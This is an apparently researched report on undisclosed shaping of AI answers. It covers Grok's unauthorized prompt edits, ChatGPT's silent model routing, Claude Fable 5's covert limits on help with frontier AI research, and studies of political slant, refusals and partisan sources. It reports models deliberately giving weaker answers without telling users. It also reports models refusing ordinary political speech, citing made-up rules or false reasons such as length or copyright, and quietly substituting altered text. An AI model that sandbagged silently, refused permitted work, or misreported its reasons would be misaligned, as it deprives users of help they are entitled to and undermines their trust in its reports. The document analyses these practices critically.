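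xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that someone had made to the prompt early that morning. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", the company said in a statement that IT-Online quotes. xAI did not say who had made the change or why. When users asked Grok, it produced what looked like the instruction, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that chatbots often make things up and are poor witnesses to their own instructions. The motive is therefore unknown. The change probably came to light so quickly because it worked badly. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed.

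xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised a review that employees could not bypass and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

In July xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users accused the company of pushing Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). That month Grok also posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on an instruction to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Although xAI had made its promise two months earlier, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction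 did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that it publish each new one automatically.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their most advanced models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

### ChatGPT's switches between models

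In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending some messages to a different model from the one the user had selected, without displaying a notice. Many affected users paid for a subscription partly to choose their model. Some were attached to GPT-4o, an older model they preferred to GPT-5 for its warmth.

OpenAI rerouted some sensitive conversations for safety. Earlier in 2025, it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with self-destructive feelings. When OpenAI announced the rerouting plan on 2 September, it gave conversations with signs of "acute distress" as an example. The blogger Manton Reece (2025) welcomed the plan and only wished it had come sooner.

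Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in conversations that did not seem to involve distress. The Decoder reported that one user, Lex, tested the system and found that it often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to a stricter model. Questions about the assistant's own personality also triggered a switch. Other users reported similar results, and some found what looked like a separate model for requests that might involve something illegal. These tests show that switching was not limited to acute distress, but they could not measure how often it happened because only OpenAI could count the switches.

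ChatGPT subscribers could not turn off the switching between models, and they complained on Reddit. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI [user interface] theater".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system and had mentioned it before (Willison, 2025). He said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. It was fair to say that OpenAI had announced the routing, but users could reasonably object that it had announced something narrower. They also had reason to expect better, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in August to make it clearer which model was answering.

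Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only people who already suspect a switch. It may not always help them either, because the switching worked message by message. If a user gets an odd reply and asks which model is active, that question is a new message and may go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply, a problem Turley's statement does not address.

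Turley also did not explain why ChatGPT named the model only when users asked. Telling someone already struggling that software had detected distress could upset them, but OpenAI could have shown the model's name beside each reply without saying why it had switched models.

On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's faster default model, and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations to it. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. If so, people in distress were getting better help. But many of the September complaints were about users being moved off the model they had chosen without knowing when it happened, and the update did not change that. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive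 Responses*, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users what model is active when asked".

### Claude Fable 5's silent limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed three kinds of request that would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead: those about cybersecurity, those about biology and chemistry, and those for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised in the post to tell users whenever this happened.

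The 319-page system card described a fourth kind, which the launch post left out. If a user asked for help developing the most advanced AI models, Fable would still answer but would be less effective, and the user would not know. The card's examples included designing chips for machine learning and building the systems that train large models. Anthropic said it would do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than one organisation in 1,000. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, quotes the passage in full.

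News reports and commentary have since confused some of these details. The card listed distillation among the targets of the visible safeguards, as the excerpt in Willison (2026) shows, but some reports say the hidden safeguard targeted it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, but according to the card, Fable would not switch models for these requests.

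Readers can no longer check this in the card itself because Anthropic has rewritten the passage, as the changelog now in its *System Card* (2026) records. The card still mentions the first version in a section on the model's welfare. There, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase apparent distress. Anthropic does not say in that section how much worse the launched version made Fable's answers.

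#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, although it admitted in the card that it was unsure how serious this risk was. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers who worried it most were also the least likely to obey. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the card, reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target.

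This explains why Anthropic limited the help but not why it did so silently. After the backlash, the company said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner "with very few false positives".

The review of the card finds this reasoning sound but incomplete. A determined rival can learn from each notice which requests the classifier catches, then reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To make that harder, the company has to widen the classifier, which then catches more harmless requests. The reviewer thinks silent limits were the kindest option for users that still met Anthropic's aims, judging only by the answers people received.

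#### How the limits came to light

People who read the system card found the passage within hours and posted it, without needing a leaked document or tests of the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the reaction as a major backlash that included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Earlier that year, developers had complained that the company had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

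Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent "without notifying me" is misaligned, meaning it does not act as its user intends. He thought the biology and cybersecurity filters could be frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic had the right to use them and was consistent in doing so. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research too.

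#### The critics' case

The most practical objection was that users couldn't tell whether the limits affected them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites conversations with friends who work on AI safety, hardly any of whom could say whether their research would count as frontier development, and who became very hesitant to use Fable. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, suggested that the model would secretly get worse at the AI side of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. The card's stated scope was much narrower, but a medical researcher who got a poor answer had no way to rule out a hidden limit.

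The review of the card likewise argues that if people worry about sabotage in 3% of their requests, the harm is far greater than if Anthropic openly switched models in 0.3% of them. The 3% is only an illustration, but it is a hundred times Anthropic's estimate of the traffic affected (0.03%). Many people thought the real figure was higher, and Anthropic had given them no way to check it.

Silent limits would also have hidden the safeguard's mistakes. When a classifier visibly blocks a harmless request, the user can complain, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. Anthropic expected very few false positives from the silent limits, but users would not have known when to report one. The company could also have widened the limits later without outsiders noticing.

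Critics also questioned the motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried. The card mentioned both safety and competing models, so readers could not tell which mattered more to Anthropic. According to the review of the card, the company had legitimate commercial reasons for the restriction but should not have presented it purely as a safety measure.

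*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why Anthropic did not use silent limits against cyberattacks, which seem more dangerous, if such limits are harder to get around. Anthropic later said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust and that it had been in a hurry, which partly answers the question. The silence therefore looks more like a shortcut for the newest safeguard than a principle about which risks call for secrecy.

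One commenter on that essay compared the policy to shadowbanning, which they said fails against skilled opponents and mostly deceives ordinary people. The commenter argued that a foreign laboratory would study the model's answers and soon learn to recognise the weakened ones. Another commenter doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research would have nothing to compare the answers with. Neither had evidence, and Anthropic withdrew the silent limits before anyone outside the company published a test of them.

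#### The reversal

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a longer statement from its developer account, which Willison reproduces, the company told users that they "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

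Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Requests that the classifier flags now go to Opus 4.8, and users see a notice each time. Developers who use the model through its API get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also invited users to report mistakes.

The company warned that visible safeguards are easier to get around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers (ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon encountered an apparent false positive when Fable switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter thought the work was still good and would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

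The visible filters on other subjects were already making mistakes. On the Wednesday, before the reversal, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day or so later, Fable answered the same question normally. Such absurd errors make a company look foolish, but users could see this one, publicise it and try again.

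#### What people objected to

Anthropic's early data showed visible switches in up to 5% of Fable sessions, while the hidden limits were supposed to affect 0.03% of traffic. The units differ, but the visible safeguards clearly affected far more people, and the hidden ones still caused the greater outcry. This suggests that people minded the secrecy more than the loss of help. However, the hidden limits applied to AI research, which many of the critics do for a living, so they might have protested loudly about an open restriction too.

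The reversal is a better comparison because Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept its subject the same. Lambert wrote on 11 June that the change met one of his main concerns but did not fully repair the broken trust. The reviewer of the card considered the matter mostly solved. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. All three objected less once the restriction was visible, but they are only three people, and all follow AI closely. A quick apology may also have helped.

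The reviewer also suggested that Fable's hidden limits were an extreme case of an ordinary practice. Every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of answer, often in ways that users cannot see and the company does not fully understand. But that training affects all users, and people can learn the model's habits. Fable's limits applied only to requests that a classifier had picked out, so the same model could give some users worse answers than others.

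### How open each company was

The table shows where each case falls on the disclosure scale (none, general policy or notice) before and after the company responded to complaints.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Nothing disclosed, though users could extract the prompt | xAI removed the line but did not yet publish its prompts |
| Grok, May 2025 | Nothing disclosed | General policy: published prompts, with gaps |
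| ChatGPT, September 2025 | General policy, narrower than the practice | General policy: ChatGPT names the model if asked |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | General policy, in the system card but not the launch post | Notice of each switch |

Published prompts count as a general policy because readers can see Grok's instructions but not which one shaped a particular answer. The instruction missing from GitHub in July counts as an undisclosed change. ChatGPT's routing is harder to classify because OpenAI disclosed in advance the part that dealt with acute distress, but confirmed the wider practice only after users had found it. Users learn from Fable's notices that a switch has happened, and the programming interface also returns a category of reason, though this is still less than a full statement of reasons.

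Anthropic had told the public more beforehand than xAI had, and its disclosure started the dispute. If it had left the passage out of the system card, outsiders would have struggled to detect a slight weakening in three requests out of 10,000. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to disclose nothing, though secrecy would depend on every employee who knew about such a limit keeping quiet. If the limit came out anyway, those companies could not point to a published policy as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

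## Political slant, refusals and choice of sources in AI answers

Someone at xAI wrote the line that kept criticism of Musk out of Grok's answers, and someone at Anthropic decided to limit Fable's help with AI research. An assistant's answers can also favour a side without anyone at the company intending it. Users can't see this kind of shaping either, and the company may not know about it. Researchers have looked for it in the positions assistants take, the requests they refuse and the websites they cite.

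### The slant that readers see

Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in an answer, which may differ from any measured lean. In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University studied it by asking 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked which way the answers leaned. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

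Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a lean in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Readers perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in models from Musk's xAI. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

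The researchers then instructed the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "complex" and "sides", and readers rated them as less slanted and of higher quality. Ratings changed most among Republicans, who also reported modestly more interest in using the models, though survey answers do not always match behavior.

The team later repeated the survey with models available by late summer 2025. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok now ranked furthest left and that only Gemini had no noticeable slant. Readers of every party rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that leaned their own way.

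These surveys measure impressions, so they don't show whether an answer is accurate. The researchers mostly chose questions about values that facts alone don't settle. Hall thinks that on questions with a factual answer, readers may see bias in a model that simply states the facts.

### What the answers argue

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the same questions to six models and judged the arguments in their answers rather than readers' impressions (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each answer made a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies OpenAI's model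 as GPT-5.5 and reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time.

The Post's test probably exaggerated the slant, because its 30-word limit left little room for a second argument. The original study had allowed longer answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. But Gemini's answers included both sides within the same limit, so the limit does not explain why the models differed so much. The Post also asked every question five times, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

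The best evidence that AI models can lean left without anyone intending it comes from models sold as alternatives to left-leaning AI. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on "conservative principles", yet Arya's answers were left-leaning 12 times as often as right-leaning. These companies wanted to remove the lean but haven't. It could come from the text that models learn from, the workers who score their answers, or both. This doesn't prove that the lean in OpenAI's models is also unintended.

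Most of this evidence is American, but the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test in Denmark. Danish political scientists and a computer scientist had chatbots fill in the questionnaires that Danish voters use to find a matching candidate. They concluded that chatbots are biased and people should not use them for political advice.

### Answers that depend on who asks

The Post's test gave the models no information about the person asking, but ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether those conversations change its political answers. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about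 candidates, policies and voting through each person's own account, asking each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which ones had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline for the difference between an answer with memory and one without.

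The second difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread), or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly differed. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

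Someone reading a single answer would not notice a shift this small, and the study did not test whether it affected anyone's vote. The results are preliminary and may understate personalisation, because a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

Using AI models as judges is another weakness. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. If a judge rated everything slightly too far left, it would do so with memory on or off, so this error could not have created the difference the Princeton team found. But a judge that missed one kind of slant could have hidden part of that difference.

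### How OpenAI and Anthropic test themselves

OpenAI scores each answer against an ideal of objectivity. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions of each question that run from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. One of the company's own models marks the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
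- amplifying that view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It found that angrily liberal prompts made answers less objective than angrily conservative ones. The company also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Because that total includes recipes, code and everything else people ask for, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

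Anthropic tests Claude for political slant by comparing its answers to prompts from opposing sides. It wants Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", as quoted in Fortune (2025). In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the model is asked to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then, in a separate prompt, to argue the opposite. A grading model checks whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. Separate scores measure how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

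The same assistant could do well on Anthropic's test and badly on OpenAI's. If it echoed the anger of left-wing and right-wing users equally, Anthropic could score it well for even-handedness, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying their views. If it gave only liberal arguments in reply to a neutrally worded question, OpenAI would count that as one-sided coverage. Anthropic's paired requests might not reveal the problem, because each request is for a particular side's arguments. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

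Graders' ratings differ even when they use the same definition. Anthropic used Claude as its grader and GPT-5 to check a sample of 250 prompts. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even when one of them only noted that the issue was complex, while Claude rated such pairs as uneven. The two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4.

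Hall, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, argues that companies should not grade themselves. His team found that AI graders often disagree with American readers about which answers are slanted. He also doubts that the public would believe a company's favourable rating of its own product, however careful the method.

### Why "neutral" has no single definition

Westwood and colleagues asked the models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. The answer from one of Google's models, which had been told to be neutral, included strong arguments on both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided. It was neutral in the sense that it gave both sides equal space.

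Accuracy can conflict with treating both sides equally. Whether executions deter murder is, at least in principle, a question of fact. If the research can't settle it, an accurate answer would have to say so, which would weaken one of the main arguments for keeping the death penalty. An answer that gave each side equal space and force would not weaken that argument. Supporters of the death penalty might therefore see the accurate answer as slanted, even though every sentence in it was true.

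A neutral answer could also be defined as one that matches the median reader's opinion. According to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades. By this definition, a neutral answer for Americans should favour keeping it. Google's balanced answer is then too far left for the United States, though it would be too far right for a country where most people oppose the death penalty. An answer that matches the median reader's opinion may also differ from the one that reader considers fair, since readers in the survey preferred unslanted answers to ones that took their side.

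Giving both sides equal space causes more trouble when one side has little support. The Post asked AI models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Gemini gave arguments for and against, while the other models gave none for conquest. Someone has to decide which questions have two sides worth presenting, and people will disagree about that decision for political reasons.

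Hall accepts that a neutral assistant may reinforce the status quo, and sees "no clean solution". He advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about, and to document when their models stay neutral and when they state a conclusion. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, likewise wants companies to disclose their values "so that when we are using them we know what we are using", as Hindi (2026) quotes in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

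Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2023 that personalisation was the real solution, because people mean different things by "neutral". Users could choose an assistant that shared their outlook, though Hall worries that it would only tell them what they already believed. The Princeton results suggest that ChatGPT's memory already shifts answers slightly towards users' own outlooks, without their asking for it.

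### Refusals and the reasons given for them

Refusals are easier to count than slant. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues for *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They sent each page, preceded by the words "repeat after me", to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to DeepSeek's chatbot. They also sent DeepSeek's chatbot a Chinese translation. During summer 2025 they set up a system to repeat the test every two weeks.

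Refusals were rare, as expected for encyclopedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The models differed much more on particular subjects than in their totals. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on subjects that China censors heavily, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures, with Joe Biden first and Donald Trump second.

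The researchers sorted the models' stated reasons into four groups: the text was too long, it broke a content policy, it contained claims the model could not verify, or it created a legal risk. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, including for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. That page was longer than about 97% of the others, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. When the researchers cut long pages to 19,000 characters and tried again, some refusals still cited length. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying.

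Dai and colleagues therefore treat these reasons as wording that the models learned in training, not as reliable accounts of why they refused. This makes a refusal less informative than it appears. A user who is told that a text is too long, for example, may shorten it when its length was not the problem. A platform's notice can be wrong too, but it should at least reflect a rule that the platform's staff or software applied.

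Sometimes the models neither repeated the text nor said they were refusing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it produced different text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes summarized the text or left out sections. The refusal rates do not include these cases, so GPT-5's rate may be low partly because it shifted to less obvious ways of declining.

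The study also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills. These percentages are based on few pages, and the rise for abortion came from two.

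To check whether chance explained the change, the researchers sent some of the abortion pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused the main "Abortion" page 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused the latter in the regular rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably had increased, but could not say why. The repeat runs also show that the result of a single request can be misleading, and the researchers sent each page only once in each regular round.

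### Criticism of restrictive governments

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by Meta's Oversight Board, tested requests that resemble ordinary political speech. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Associated Press reported the results in July 2026.

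The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others. There was no gap when the researchers asked for an opinion on a leader or government, which the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. The models also refused more than 90% of requests for material involving violence.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The Board's figures for several other models conflict. According to its text, Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but according to its table on Taiwan, the model refused a quarter of them. A ranking of the models would depend on which figures are right, but the overall gap does not.

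Some refusals cited rules that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, and once wrote that it could not criticise him "or any other political leader". It wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi could have mistaken the refusal for an even-handed policy.

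The Board does not claim to know the cause but suggests that training data, later training and company policy may all contribute. Local law alone can't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects free speech. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. It may have learned to treat disputes involving China as sensitive, regardless of local law.

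Concern for the user's safety is another possible cause. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, which could reasonably suggest that the user was there and might be arrested. Of the explanations models generated for why there were no good reasons to protest, 57% mentioned risk when the government was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was permissive. The Board warns that a protester in Brisbane might get less help with a flyer about China. That is plausible because the researchers sent their requests from Australia, but none of the prompts mentioned a protest there. The researchers also tested the underlying models with extra filters switched off, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

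Government influence can reach a model without any contact between officials and the company. A study by scholars at American universities, published in Nature in May 2026, compared chatbots' answers in different languages. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have influenced, but found no evidence that any government had set out to change chatbots' answers, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

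### Partisan sites that look like local news

OpenAI left web search out of its bias test, but an assistant that searches can also pick up a slant from the pages it finds. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots on election questions before the 2026 midterms and published the results in Politico on 25 September. Its analysts checked the answers for 12 partisan sites that present themselves as local news, six on each side. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers and identified a site as partisan in only one, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

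The name of a source may not be enough for a reader to identify who is behind it. Of two sites covering Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. Neither name shows this, and a reader could easily confuse the first with the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local paper that reported who owned the two sites. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

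ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave about 24 answers, so small differences mean little. Perplexity's 54.2% and Claude's 50% are one answer apart. NewsGuard also chose prompts that involved the 12 sites, so the share for ordinary election questions is probably lower. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

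Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The difference may therefore reflect the amount of material available rather than a left-leaning bias in the chatbots or their search tools. If so, a political group could get its material into more answers by publishing more of it.

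## Trust in AI assistants and where the comparison with platforms breaks down

Conservative critics already accuse AI assistants of the bias they saw in platforms. In 2026 Fox News reported complaints that chatbots rely on left-leaning media and silence opposing views. It cited studies by the Media Research Center, the group behind the poll about the laptop story. It is harder to tell how many users agree, because most surveys about AI cover the accuracy of its answers or the responsibility of its makers, not whether it favours a side.

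### Who uses assistants, and why

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, and 49% said they used AI chatbots. When Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used one, 33% said yes. That 33% included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so the real increase was probably larger than 16 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use chatbots.

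Fewer people get news from chatbots than from platforms. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of adults did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Among adults who ever got news from chatbots, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But many people read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In February, 60% of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results.

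Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and Britain, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. In the six countries with earlier figures, weekly use of assistants such as ChatGPT rose from 34% to 51% in a year. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 75% of people who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. Yet only 21% said they used AI because it was more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited convenience.

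That 75% leaves out people who distrusted AI too much to ask it anything. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Pew that doubts about accuracy were a major reason they don't. A survey of AI users may therefore miss many of the people who trust AI least, whereas a survey of Facebook users would include most of the users who distrusted Facebook, because they kept using it.

Trust also varies between surveys. Among people who use chatbots for news, 72% trusted the answers in the nine-country survey, but only 44% did in another Reuters Institute study, the Digital News Report. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. Some users may trust chatbots because they distrust the alternatives. Chatbot users interviewed by the research centre CNTI in October 2025 expressed "a general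 trust of AI chatbots alongside a general distrust of news media" (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026). MRC Free Speech America, a campaigning arm of the Media Research Center, worries that such users don't notice slant.

### What the trust questions measure

Pew's February survey found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs, privacy or political bias, and none of the survey questions Pew published mentions bias. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. Both findings are about feelings towards companies rather than judgements of the answers their assistants give.

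Other surveys asked about the information itself. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked whether it is reliable and factual. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026), a poll of registered voters, compared its accuracy with that of information from candidates. A survey by the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis, presented in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026), asked how often people trust political information from different sources but not why.

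The survey of 2,585 voters described in The Center Square's news report *Poll* comes closest to measuring perceived bias. But it combined accuracy and bias in a single question about "accurate and unbiased" information, so someone who thinks AI is neutral but often wrong could give the same answer as someone who thinks it is accurate but slanted.

| Survey | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
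|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Whether companies are responsible | 59% had little or no confidence |
| AP-NORC | July–August 2026 | Accuracy | 49% were not confident, 9% were very or extremely confident |
| caucusai | May 2026 | Accuracy about candidates | 14% rated AI more accurate, 36% the candidates |
| Shin | October 2025 | Trust in political information | 12% trusted chatbots most of the time or more |
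| The Center Square | June 2026 | Accuracy and bias together | 57% had little or no trust |

Respondents to the Weidenbaum survey trusted chatbots less than social media, which 20% trusted at least most of the time, and traditional media, which 37% did. More than half almost never trusted chatbots for political information. However, only about two in ten had used them for it in the past week, so many were judging something they had little experience with. About one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots. The parties differed much more on traditional media, which over half of Democrats and roughly a quarter of Republicans trusted.

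Republicans are more likely than Democrats to suspect platforms of censorship, but they now have more confidence than Democrats in AI companies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share lacking confidence in these companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Axios reports a similar change in its 2026 poll on company reputations, in which OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two years earlier, the gap was one point.

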